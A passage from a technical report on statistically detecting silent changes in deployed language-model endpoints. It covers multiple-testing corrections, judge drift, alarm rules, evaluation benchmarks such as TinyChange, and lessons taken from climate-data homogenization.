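Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 endpoints every hour, which makes 4,536 tests a day. At the 1% level, these tests would raise about 45 false alarms a day even if no endpoint changed. Over the endpoints' combined 42.8 years of tracking, the same tests would have raised about 3,700 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule and reported 37 changes in total.

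Pairs multiply the problem. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so daily tests at the 1% level would raise about two false alarms a day.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a whole set of tests. The Bonferroni correction limits this rate by dividing the permitted rate by the number of tests and using the result as the p-value threshold for each test. It works however the tests are related. To keep the rate for 190 pairs at or below 5%, a pair should raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00026, which requires a shift of about 3.65 standard errors instead of the 1.96 required for a single test.

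This correction becomes impractical over long periods. For a year of hourly tests on 189 endpoints, each p-value would have to be below 3 in 100 million to raise an alarm. A permutation test with ten samples on each side cannot produce a p-value below about 1 in 92,000, so it would never raise one.

A continuous monitor needs a false-alarm rate that is tolerable across the whole fleet. With an average run length of 465 daily measurements per system, a fleet of 20 averages one false alarm every 23 days. To reduce this to one a year, the observer would have to raise the CUSUM threshold h from 5 to about 7.7. The average delay in detecting a break of one standard deviation would then rise from 10 days to about 16.

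The false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported breaks, is a more lenient standard. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values and comparing each with a threshold that rises with its rank. Suppose ten systems are tested at 5%, the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018, and the rest are above 0.1. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for every system, so only two are reported as breaks. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds for the four smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so all four are reported.

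The gain is small when systems in the fleet rarely change. On a day when nothing has changed, every reported break is false, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5% still allows a false alarm on up to one such day in twenty.

Pairs that share a system are not independent, so the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee may not hold. According to *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025), the guarantee requires a form of positive dependence. The noise in A − B and A − C is positively correlated, but the noise in A − B and B − C is negatively correlated. Among the three differences between any three systems, at least two are negatively correlated with each other, whichever way the observer subtracts. Without the required dependence, the false discovery rate can be higher by a factor of up to about the natural logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy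 p-values and e-values* (2025). For 190 pairs that factor is about 5.2, so an intended rate of 5% could in the worst case be about 26%.

In *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), Wang and Ramdas proved that e-BH, a version of the procedure for e-values, needs no assumption about dependence. It reports the k largest e-values if each is at least K/(kα), where K is the number of tests and α the permitted rate. With 190 pairs and a rate of 5%, a single shifted pair would need an e-value of 3,800. But a local break in one system shifts 19 pairs, and if all 19 e-values are large enough, each needs to reach only 200. However, e-BH has lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that it often produces far fewer false discoveries than its limit allows, which means that it also misses real ones.

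### Correlated answers and days

Kaplan's self-interest battery has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, or 180 prompts. A slight change in hardware may change the answers to all six paraphrases of a borderline question at once. If such changes have a correlation of 0.5 within a question, the variance of the average is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times what it would be for independent answers, so the 180 answers are only as informative as 51 independent ones. An observer who ignored this and used the usual 5% threshold would raise a false alarm in 29% of comparisons.

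The bootstrap can take this grouping into account. The observer draws 30 questions at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the paraphrases of each question, on both dates and for every system. Repeating the draw thousands of times shows how much the measured difference varies. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* resamples whole research proposals this way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) likewise keeps two models' answers to the same question together.

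Whether to resample the questions depends on the claim. An observer who claims only that a system now scores lower on these 30 questions needs to allow only for variation in the answers. To claim that the system has become more self-interested, the observer must also allow for the other questions that the battery might have contained. That allowance can be large. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested rankings of ten models by resampling both the prompts and repeated runs of the judge. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, two to seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from noise, mainly because the benchmarks contained a limited sample of prompts.

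When scores on successive days are correlated, the observer should shuffle blocks of days rather than single days. For example, cutting a 60-day record into twelve five-day blocks keeps runs of high or low scores intact within each block. Each block should be longer than the correlation lasts, and the observer should shuffle the blocks in the same order for every system so that shared movements stay aligned. Using blocks raises the smallest possible p-value. Twelve blocks can be divided into two groups of six in only 924 ways, so the minimum is about 0.002, which is too large to meet the Bonferroni threshold for 190 pairs.

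### One baseline for every comparison

The Stability Monitor of Leshin and colleagues compares every new measurement with the same baseline until it raises an alarm. If that baseline happens to be unusual, it skews every later comparison.

When the baseline is the same size as each later measurement, any two comparisons with it have a correlation of ½. An observer who combined ten of them as if they were independent, and tested the result at the 5% level, would raise a false alarm 40% of the time. With fifty comparisons, the figure would be 70%. A baseline with twenty times as many answers would reduce these rates to 10% and 28%, but the rate would still rise as more comparisons were combined.

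E-values have the same difficulty if the observer combines them incorrectly. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) gives several formulas for turning a p-value into an e-value, including 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. Multiplying five such e-values in a row gives 3,125, far above the threshold of 20 for a 5% false alarm limit, but averaging them gives 5.

Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value, however they depend on each other. The product is valid if they are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones. E-values from comparisons with a shared random baseline don't generally meet either condition, because a run of high e-values makes it more likely that the baseline was unusual and that the next e-value will be high too.

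Even the average is valid only on a date chosen in advance. An observer who wants to check the result after each measurement can divide the gambler's starting unit among the planned dates. With 100 planned measurements, each gets a stake of 1/100, and the alarm sounds when the e-values add up to 2,000. If every e-value were 5, the total would reach only 500 and the alarm would not sound.

Leshin and colleagues cite general references, including the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), but don't state which rule they use to combine the evidence. Their monitor found Moonshot's endpoint completely stable in November 2025, so a shared baseline does not always cause false alarms. A safer design would split a large set of baseline answers into portions and use each portion once. If the answers are independent, the comparisons would be too, and the observer could multiply the e-values.

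### When a judge change cancels

Changing the judge or its instructions can move scores more than most changes in the systems themselves. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Zhu had ChatGPT grade the same eight saved Gemini answers with three versions of the grading instructions. With the oldest version, ChatGPT failed all eight answers for lacking the three required sections, and the average score was 0 out of 10. With the two newer versions, it passed them all, and the averages were 8 and 10. This is an extreme case with very few answers. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, average scores moved by at most 7 points on a 100-point scale.

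Comparison with peers removes such a movement only under certain conditions, which follow from a formula in Fiedler's paper. Let θ be the share of a system's answers that are really correct, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The measured score is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the judge is equally accurate for systems A and B, the difference between their scores is

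p(A) − p(B) = J × (θ(A) − θ(B)), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

A change of judge therefore doesn't affect the gap between the two systems' scores if it leaves J the same for both. Suppose A is correct 90% of the time and B 60%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A then scores 86.5% and B 61%. If a new judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, both scores fall by 5 points and the gap stays at 25.5 points.

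If the new judge instead accepts 85% of correct answers and still 10% of wrong ones, A's score falls by 9 points and B's by 6. The gap shrinks by 3 points, which looks like a local break even though the judge applies the same standard to both. As with refusal rates, choosing peers whose scores are close to the target's largely avoids this problem.

They don't help if the new judge is biased against one system's style. In the next table, all four systems are correct 80% of the time and none changes. Both judges accept 10% of wrong answers, but the new one rejects more correct answers, especially long ones.

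| System | Style | Correct answers accepted, old judge | Correct answers accepted, new judge | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wordy | 95% | 85% | 78 | 70 |
| B | Terse | 95% | 92.5% | 78 | 76 |
| C | Terse | 95% | 92.5% | 78 | 76 |
| D | Terse | 95% | 92.5% | 78 | 76 |

Only the pairs that include A shift, each by 6 points. Counting shifted pairs would attribute a break to A, and collecting more answers would only make this false result look more certain.

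Fiedler found large differences of this kind in real judges. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Fiedler measured this bias at only one time. In a difference series, such a bias creates a false break only if the judge changes.

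The formula θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/J corrects for judge errors, but the values of q₁ and q₀ must come from answers by the system being scored. In the table, correcting A's score with B's values gives A 72.7 and B 80, which widens the false gap from 6 to 7.3 points. With A's own values, both score 80. In the biology test, using one set of values for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. A different correction, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

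*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* shows that updating a judge model can shift its scores unevenly. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as the judge of machine-learning research proposals, it scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. If an update shifted the scores of system answers in the same way, a weak target among strong peers would seem to have got worse. In another case, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A judge like that would push every difference series towards zero and could hide a real break.

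### Pinned judges, saved answers and anchors

The simplest precaution is to keep the judge model and its instructions fixed, though some noise remains. Ayyagari ran four hosted judges ten times on the same pairs of answers at temperature zero, and the model version reported by each endpoint did not change. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flips almost averaged out and never changed whether a model beat the baseline overall. A bigger limitation is that providers retire models. Ayyagari had planned to compare two Gemini Pro versions as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Running an open-weight judge on the observer's own machine avoids this problem.

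If the judge does change, the observer can use the new version to regrade saved answers from before the suspected break. In the table above, A's old answers would then score 70, the same as its new ones, and the break would disappear. The observer should regrade the peers' answers too, because otherwise the difference series would mix old and new standards.

Converting old scores to new ones with a formula is less work than rescoring the old answers, but it is often inadequate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, for both judge updates tested, a straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The study proposes testing a new judge before adopting it, with about 200 gradings of a small fixed set of items. If more than half the scores land on one value, the new judge counts as unusable. If the ranking changes more than it does when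 one judge grades the same items twice, the old answers need rescoring. A conversion formula is enough only if the scores have simply shifted. The researchers set these limits after seeing much of their data, and the only independent test comes from two later pairs of commercial models.

Li uses a fixed anchor set of 200 human-scored answers to detect changes in the judge during monitoring. The current judge regrades one anchor for every five new product answers. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors. One betting test tracks the gap between the judge's and the humans' scores on the anchors, and another tracks the product. If the product alarm sounds first, the monitor waits for a set number of product answers, called the guard window, before attributing the change to the product. If the anchor alarm sounds within that window, the monitor attributes the change to the judge.

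In one experiment, Li made the judge's instructions stricter. With a guard window of 50 answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs. A window of 300 reduced this to 10. On a second set of data, where the stricter instructions had a larger effect, the longer window reduced the errors from 5 to none. An observer who collects 200 answers a day takes a day and a half to fill a window of 300. Too few anchors can make the method useless. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 answers, the monitor attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product.

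Li monitored a single product, but monitoring a fleet requires anchors in each system's style. Suppose one anchor in ten is wordy and the judge changes as in the table above. The anchors then fall by 2.6 points on average, which leaves 5.4 of A's 8-point fall unexplained. Separate human-scored sets for 20 systems would be expensive, but regrading stored answers is enough to detect a change in the judge. Human scores are necessary only to show which judge is more accurate.

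The rule can also miss a real break that happens at about the same time as a judge change, because it treats the judge as the cause whenever both alarms sound within the window. The observer should therefore repeat the comparison with rescored answers.

### The request path and the time of day

The software that sends prompts and reads replies can also cause a false alarm. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 endpoints on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 output tokens, they returned errors for Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests. A program that recorded missing answers as zeros would have reported a break in several models at once. Errors should therefore be recorded separately from answers. Querying the provider directly helps show whether a problem is limited to the relay service.

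The judge's replies can fail in the same way. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were in a format the program couldn't read. If the program discards such verdicts, a small change in how the judge writes can alter which answers are counted. Ayyagari solved this by using a setting that forces the judge to choose from a fixed list of verdicts.

Leshin and colleagues point out that load on a provider's servers varies over the day, which can affect the answers. An hourly monitor that compares the last ten hours with the ten before them will sometimes compare day with night. Chauvin and colleagues used 24-hour windows for their live monitoring. Each window contains every hour of the day once, so a regular daily cycle cancels out. Weekly cycles need windows of whole weeks, which slow the detection of changes. The observer should also measure the target and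 its peers at the same times, in random order. Comparing the target with its peers doesn't remove load effects completely, because each provider has its own busy hours.

### Peers that change or disappear

Retiring a peer can cause a false alarm when the target is compared with its peers' average. Suppose three peers normally score 70, 80 and 90, and the target scores 80. If the provider retires the best peer, the peers' average falls from 80 to 75, and the target seems to have risen by 5 points relative to its peers. The observer can prevent this by subtracting each peer's usual score before averaging. Each peer's normal score is then zero, so losing one doesn't move the average.

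A replacement peer needs its own usual level before it can join the average, so the observer should measure it alongside the old peer for several weeks. Providers often announce retirement dates, which leaves time for this overlap. If a peer moves to a new version, the observer should treat it as a new system from that date.

### An alarm rule and its delay

A practical rule can require that a change is persistent, large enough to matter, visible against several peers, and repeatable on fresh probes.

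Requiring a deviation to **persist** filters out single odd days. An observer could raise an alarm only after a system has spent three days in a row more than two standard deviations from its usual position relative to the fleet, always in the same direction. A CUSUM also requires persistence, but gives more weight to larger deviations. The table compares the average number of days before an alarm, assuming independent normal noise. The CUSUM's threshold is h = 9.5, which gives it about the same false alarm rate as the three-day rule, according to a standard approximation.

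| Size of break (standard deviations) | One day beyond 2 | Three successive days beyond 2 | CUSUM, h = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no break) | 22 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 296 | 19 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In a fleet of 20, acting on single days would cause nearly one false alarm a day, while the three-day rule and CUSUM would each cause about one every six years. CUSUM is much better than the three-day rule at detecting small breaks. Correlated noise weakens both rules. For example, if a day beyond the limit were followed by another 20% of the time, the three-day rule would raise about ten false alarms a year across the fleet.

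**A minimum size** filters out changes too small to matter. The lenient version requires only that the estimated change be at least, for example, 3 points. It adds almost no delay in detecting a clear break, but it will never report a lasting 2-point change at a very stable endpoint. The strict version, as in the test by Bastian and colleagues, requires evidence that the true change exceeds 3 points. With daily noise of 2 points, that typically takes 2 days for a 6-point break, 11 days for a 4-point break and 43 days for a 3.5-point break.

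**Agreement among peers** guards against false alarms caused by a break in one peer. The observer could require the target to have shifted in the same direction against at least four of five peers, including one from another company and, if possible, a frozen local copy. This check usually adds no delay, because each target-peer pair will typically have shifted by three to five standard errors by the time the CUSUM above raises an alarm. It can't detect a judge's bias against the target's style, because that bias would shift all five pairs.

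**A repeat on fresh probes** is necessary because noise often helps to trigger an alarm, which makes the first estimate of a break too large on average. The observer needs a reserve set of prompts that were not used to raise the alarm, with answers stored from before the break, and one version of the judge should grade the old and new answers together. The repeat takes about a day. At the 5% level it removes 19 out of 20 alarms caused by chance, but with 80% power it also rejects one real break in five. Allowing a second attempt reduces that loss to one in 25, but it takes another day and nearly doubles the number of false confirmations.

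With all four conditions and the easy version of the minimum size, a break of three standard deviations takes about five days to confirm, and a break of one standard deviation takes about 20. Waiting for the judge's anchors may add a day or two. Rules this slow miss short episodes. The Grok incident of July 2025 lasted 16 hours, so daily probes would have measured it at most once. An observer who cares about such episodes can probe hourly and send an unconfirmed warning whenever a single measurement is more than five standard deviations from its usual level. If the noise is normal, this adds about one false warning every ten years for a fleet of 20 systems measured hourly. Real measurements have extreme values more often than normal noise does, so the observer should check the limit against past data.

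## How is a detector shown to work?

The delays and false alarm rates given so far mostly come from formulas that assume well-behaved noise, which real endpoints may not have. To measure how a detector performs, researchers need cases where someone knows whether and when the model changed. They can plant changes in a model they control, but this gives a detection rate only for the kinds of change they thought of planting. They can also monitor commercial endpoints, where the changes are real but providers seldom say what happened.

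### TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of an open model. The copies form five scales, and the amount of alteration doubles from one copy to the next:

- ordinary fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples
- LoRA fine-tuning on the same numbers of examples
- removing between 0.1% and 100% of the weights, chosen by their size
- removing the same shares of the weights at random
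- adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation between 0.00003 and 1

The fine-tuning examples are real conversations between people and GPT-4. They resemble what many models already write, so training on them changes a model only subtly.

In their paper on logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used each detector to compare every original model with itself 1,000 times, as a null test, and every copy with its original 1,000 times. Each comparison used ten answers to each prompt from each side. When collecting logprobs, they mixed their prompts with random user requests to imitate the batch effects of a busy server.

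Each detector was scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of real changes that a detector catches against its false alarm rate, for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered copy scores higher than a randomly chosen null test, so guessing would give 0.5. Suppose three null tests score 1, 2 and 4, and three comparisons with altered copies score 3, 5 and 6. The altered copy scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

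| Method (five models) | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap a good deal, so the overall scores alone don't establish that logprob tracking is the better detector. The results at individual scales are stronger evidence. Logprob tracking kept an AUC of about 0.9 or more even when only 0.1% of the weights were missing. The algebra questions reached that level only when about 6% were missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which barely changes the weights.

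### The same benchmark with other models and settings

In the B3IT paper, Chauvin and colleagues used TinyChange again, with longer scales and nine models of up to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning went up to 4,096 examples, and the smallest share of weights removed was about one in a million. Every detector had 50 reference answers per prompt. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, somewhat below logprob tracking. Its AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

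Model Equality Testing at temperature zero was the best alternative to B3IT that also works without logprobs. It scored 0.61 at B3IT's yearly cost and 0.88 at thirty times that. The 0.67 in the earlier paper came from a version that sampled at temperature 1, which may partly explain the low score.

The scores in the two papers aren't comparable, because an overall AUC depends on the mix of changes tested. A copy with all its weights removed is trivial to detect, but it counts as much as a copy with one weight in a thousand removed. Including more tiny changes in the test therefore lowers every detector's average.

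B3IT's score may also slightly overstate its performance, because Chauvin and colleagues chose its settings after seeing how various combinations performed on TinyChange. They varied the competing methods' settings too, which makes the comparison fairer, but a test on models that weren't used to choose the settings would be more convincing.

### How an AUC translates into alarms

For a monitor that runs every hour, even a 1% false alarm rate is too high. At 0.1%, it would still raise about nine false alarms a year at each endpoint. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at false alarm rates this low.

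Suppose two detectors both have an AUC of 0.915. The first detects every change moderately well, and its scores follow a normal distribution with and without a change. It would catch 62% of changes at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 12% at a rate of 0.1%. The second detects 83% of changes perfectly and the rest no better than chance, so it would still catch 83% at a rate of 0.1%.

Logprob tracking is probably closer to the second detector, since LoRA accounts for many of its failures. But the published average isn't enough to confirm this, and a user would learn more from the detection rate at a stated, very low false alarm rate. An AUC for single comparisons also doesn't measure how long the detector takes to detect a change.

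A more basic limit of TinyChange is that it only alters weights. Of the incidents that companies have publicly explained, only OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the weights. The others came from changes to system prompts, default settings or the software that serves the model. A high score on TinyChange is therefore good evidence that a detector would detect fine-tuning, but weak evidence that it would detect most of the changes users have complained about.

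### Five changes to a live server

Leshin and colleagues planted more kinds of change, but far fewer changes in total, in the hourly tests of Stability Monitor on their own server.

| Change | Example | Measurements until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit weights | 1 |
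| Sampling temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The monitor raised exactly one alarm per change and no others. Of these experiments, only this one ran the whole procedure, with a baseline, repeated measurements and a rule for raising the alarm, so only this one measured a detection delay.

Five changes are too few to estimate a detection rate. A monitor that caught only 55% of such changes in the long run would still catch all five about once in 20 attempts. The evidence on false alarms is even weaker. When n measurements of an unchanged system produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After fifty such measurements, it could still be about 6%, or a false alarm every few days if the monitor takes a measurement every few hours. The temperature result is the most informative of the five because it shows roughly where the monitor starts to miss changes.

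### Live campaigns

Live monitoring tests a detector against real servers and real changes. Over more than four months, the logprob tracking campaign collected over 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes among its 189 endpoints, but no provider confirmed any. Chauvin and colleagues had asked providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, so they never asked a provider about most of the 37.

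The pattern of the alarms offers some indirect evidence. If alarms had been equally frequent on all endpoints, OpenAI's would have had about six in the time that Chauvin and colleagues tracked them. They had none. With equal rates, the chance of that is about 0.3%, or 3% after allowing for the possibility that any of the ten providers might have stood out. The alarms are therefore unlikely to be noise that affects every endpoint alike, although some providers may have more erratic servers.

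Two of the suspected changes each appeared in both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, which makes a chance fluctuation less likely. Chauvin and colleagues stress that 34 of the 37 changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. But most of the endpoints they tracked served such models, so a large majority was likely anyway.

The B3IT campaign was shorter, at 23 days. Of 93 candidate endpoints, 53 had at least one border input, and Chauvin and colleagues checked those 53 daily. They counted a change only if the average distance from the reference answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. An unchanged endpoint rarely reaches 0.5 on even one day, so four days in a row would be practically impossible by chance. Eight endpoints met the condition, and most or all of them very probably did change.

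Outside evidence directly supports one of the eight. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January. This was a large change, so it doesn't show that B3IT can detect subtle ones outside the laboratory.

Eight changes in 23 days work out to 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate that logprob tracking found. The two campaigns covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often deployed systems change.

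Stability Monitor's alarm over Parasail's hardware switch is the only one in these campaigns that a provider confirmed directly. It shows that the monitor can detect a real change that nobody had planted, and that a correct alarm doesn't always mean a new model. But one confirmed alarm can't establish what share of alarms are correct, and providers may be more willing to admit that a machine failed than that they switched to a cheaper model.

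Live campaigns also can't be used to count missed changes, because nobody has a full list of the changes that occurred. An observer could compile a partial list from changelogs, collecting every announced redirect or update at the monitored endpoints, and calculate the share that the detector flagged. That share would probably be too high, since providers are more likely to announce large changes than small ones.

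### Why these tests don't show that a break is local

All the planted changes described above affect one model, and the detector compares that model's answers with its earlier ones. The tests include no peers and no change common to all systems, so c(t) in the additive model stays at zero. A detector that labelled every alarm a local break would therefore always be right.

The same detector could mislabel most of its alarms in a real fleet. Suppose that each of 20 systems has 0.86 local breaks a year, the rate from the logprob campaign, and that the judge changes twice a year, shifting every system's scores each time. The detector would raise about 17 alarms for local breaks and 40 for changes in the judge. If it called them all local, 70% of its labels would be wrong. Logprob tracking and B3IT don't use a judge, which removes one important shared cause, but a relay service or the observer's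 software can still affect every endpoint.

The live campaigns don't test the claim either, and the changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud show how hard it would be to score. Chauvin and colleagues were also monitoring this model at Fireworks and Baseten, according to the list of endpoints in the B3IT paper, and they report no lasting change there. The change at Hyperbolic is local if its peers are Fireworks and Baseten, but it may be a shared change if its only peer is Atlas Cloud. If Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud both replaced the model because its successor had come out, as Chauvin and colleagues suspect, each made its own change for a common reason. Even with complete information from the hosts, whether to label the change local or shared would depend partly on how those terms are defined.

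Two earlier experiments each cover part of the problem. Li planted changes in a judge but monitored only one product. Bridgeford and Helm simulated a whole fleet but did not change the measurement.

### Blind tests in climate science

Climatologists have gone further in testing methods that compare a series with its neighbours. The simulations by Menne and Williams included networks with no breaks, breaks in the target only, breaks in the neighbours only, and breaks everywhere. They showed that the pairwise algorithm is barely affected by breaks in the neighbours. When there were no breaks, the pairwise algorithm was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the test against an average of neighbours. When the target had two breaks and the neighbours had none, the pairwise algorithm found only 44% of the breaks, while the averaging test found 55%. However, 5.6% of the pairwise algorithm's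 reports were false, compared with 21% for the averaging test.

However, Menne and Williams tested their own algorithm on data they had designed. They also placed the breaks at random dates, so they never deliberately gave several stations a break at the same time.

*Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) describes a European project that dealt with both problems. Venema alone generated the artificial data. Anyone could download the networks and submit corrected versions, and he revealed the true breaks only after the deadline. Participants submitted 25 contributions based on 13 algorithms. Williams and Menne entered their pairwise algorithm, which is listed in the results as USHCN, after the network of American stations they produce data for.

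The main artificial networks had 5, 9 or 15 stations and covered 100 years. Each station had about five breaks per century, at random dates. The break sizes were drawn from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.8°C for temperature. Some stations also had a gradual local trend. To imitate climate change, each network had its own smooth trend shared by all its stations.

In 30% of the networks, 30% of the stations also had breaks at the same time. The size of each break combined a random number shared by the affected stations, weighted 80%, and a number specific to that station, weighted 20%. These breaks are nearly equal, so they almost cancel in the difference between two affected stations, typically leaving a gap of only about 0.2°C.

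Venema and colleagues define the probability of detection as the share of real breaks that an algorithm finds, and the probability of false detection as the share of years without a break in which it wrongly reports one. Most algorithms had a probability of false detection well below the intended 5%. The pairwise algorithm had the lowest, and its probability of detection was also very good.

These false detection figures are easy to confuse with those of Menne and Williams, who divided false reports by all reports. The following table shows how the two measures relate for a century with five breaks and 95 years without a break, using an algorithm that finds 67% of real breaks, as the pairwise algorithm did in its developers' tests.

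| Probability of false detection | Real breaks found | False reports | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.35 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 1% | 3.35 | 0.95 | 22% |
| 5% | 3.35 | 4.75 | 59% |

When breaks are rare, most reported breaks can be false even if the false detection rate is low. This applies to any AI endpoint that changes once or twice a year but is measured every day.

Venema and colleagues also measured how far the corrected temperatures were from the true ones. The typical monthly error was 0.57°C before correction. The pairwise algorithm reduced it to 0.39°C and made almost no station worse, while the best complete contributions reached 0.34°C. One contribution, which tested each station without comparing it with its neighbours, raised the error to 0.66°C. This is probably the clearest evidence in any field that comparing with peers is worth the effort, because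 the data also contained real changes common to many stations, which could not be recognised as common from one station's record.

Two other findings bear on how to test AI monitors. First, results depended heavily on who ran the algorithm. Expert users of MASH, for example, cut the monthly error by 37%, but a first-time user who corrected a smaller set of stations increased it by 9%. Second, the "unchanged" data sometimes contained breaks. The artificial networks imitated real records from which experts had supposedly removed all breaks, but some remained, so Venema and colleagues had to leave out five of the 20 networks.

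Errors are harder to correct when most of them go in the same direction. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, ran many randomly varied versions of the pairwise algorithm on a set of artificial networks. When the planted errors were mostly in one direction, the algorithm removed only part of the resulting bias. Williams and colleagues concluded that the rise in American maximum temperatures had probably been underestimated even after correction. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is a fleet in which most hosts adopt the same cheaper software within a few weeks.

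### A matching test for AI systems

No published test of an AI monitor seems to cover both local and shared changes across a fleet. A suitable test could use a dozen open-weight models on the tester's own servers and a judge that scores their answers every day. Each run would last 60 simulated days, and any change would start on a random day in the middle third.

| Condition | What the tester changes | Correct report |
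|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | No alarm |
| Local break | The target's weights, system prompt, settings or serving software | A break in the target, with its date |
| Shared change | The judge or its instructions | A shared change and no local break |
| Both at once | The target and the judge on the same day | A shared change and a break in the target |
| Changed peer | One peer, but not the target | A break in that peer and none in the target |

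Results need to be reported separately for each condition. A detector that uses only the target's own scores would do well with no change, a local break or a changed peer, and would often seem to do well when both changes happen together. It would fail completely on shared changes, but its average over the five conditions could still be close to 80%. A detector that subtracts a single peer's scores would handle shared changes but wrongly flag the target when the peer breaks.

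The runs in which both the judge and the target change should include some where the two changes have opposite effects on the target's scores. If the judge becomes 4 points stricter on the day the target improves by 4 points, the target's scores stay the same, and the only sign of either change is a 4-point drop in its peers' scores.

Shared changes should also vary in how evenly they affect the fleet. A judge that lowers every score by the same amount is the easy case, and one that penalises long answers is much harder. The tester could follow the climate benchmark and insert a mostly shared break into some systems. In some of the changed-peer runs, most of the peers should change on the same day, which is the hardest case for counting shifted pairs.

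Four scores would describe the results:

- **Detection** is the share of planted changes that cause an alarm before the run ends.
- **Delay** is the number of days from the change to the alarm. Missed changes should count as the longest possible delay. Otherwise a detector that catches only the five easiest of ten breaks, after 3 days each, would look faster than one that catches all ten after 10 days.
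- **Correct attribution** is the share of alarms after a planted change that name the right system, or correctly report that the change was shared. Counting only runs with an alarm avoids penalising a missed change twice.
- **False alarms** should appear both as a number per system per year and as a share of all alarms. The share in the test will be much lower than in practice, because most of the test runs contain a change.

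About 100 runs per condition would be enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within 8 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its attributions are wrong, a detector would have to get 59 out of 59 right, or make at most three errors in about 155. Showing that it raises at most one false alarm a year for the whole fleet would take at least three years of data in which no system's behaviour changes and no alarm occurs, or 19 runs of 60 days.

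The tester can keep the cost down by storing thousands of answers from each version of each model, as TinyChange does, and drawing each day's answers from the store at random. These draws don't reproduce busy hours or noise that persists from day to day, so some runs should use servers under a realistic, changing load. Commercial endpoints would provide the most realistic noise, but they are unsuitable for the no-change condition because a provider might alter one during the test, and the tester would then count a correct alarm as false.

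The people who run the detector should not be the ones who plant the changes. They should finalize its settings on one group of models, then submit their reports on another group before learning the answers. The practice data should omit at least one type of planted change, since the next real incident may not resemble any earlier one.

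## What does an alarm establish, and what can escape detection?

When an alarm has passed every check, the observer knows that the target's answers to a certain set of prompts changed relative to its peers' answers around a certain date. The observer does not yet know what caused the change, whether it harms anyone, or whether anyone intended it.

Most of the documented incidents had causes other than new weights, even though new weights are an obvious explanation. The border-input method doesn't help identify the cause, because Chauvin and colleagues designed it to react to a change of any origin.

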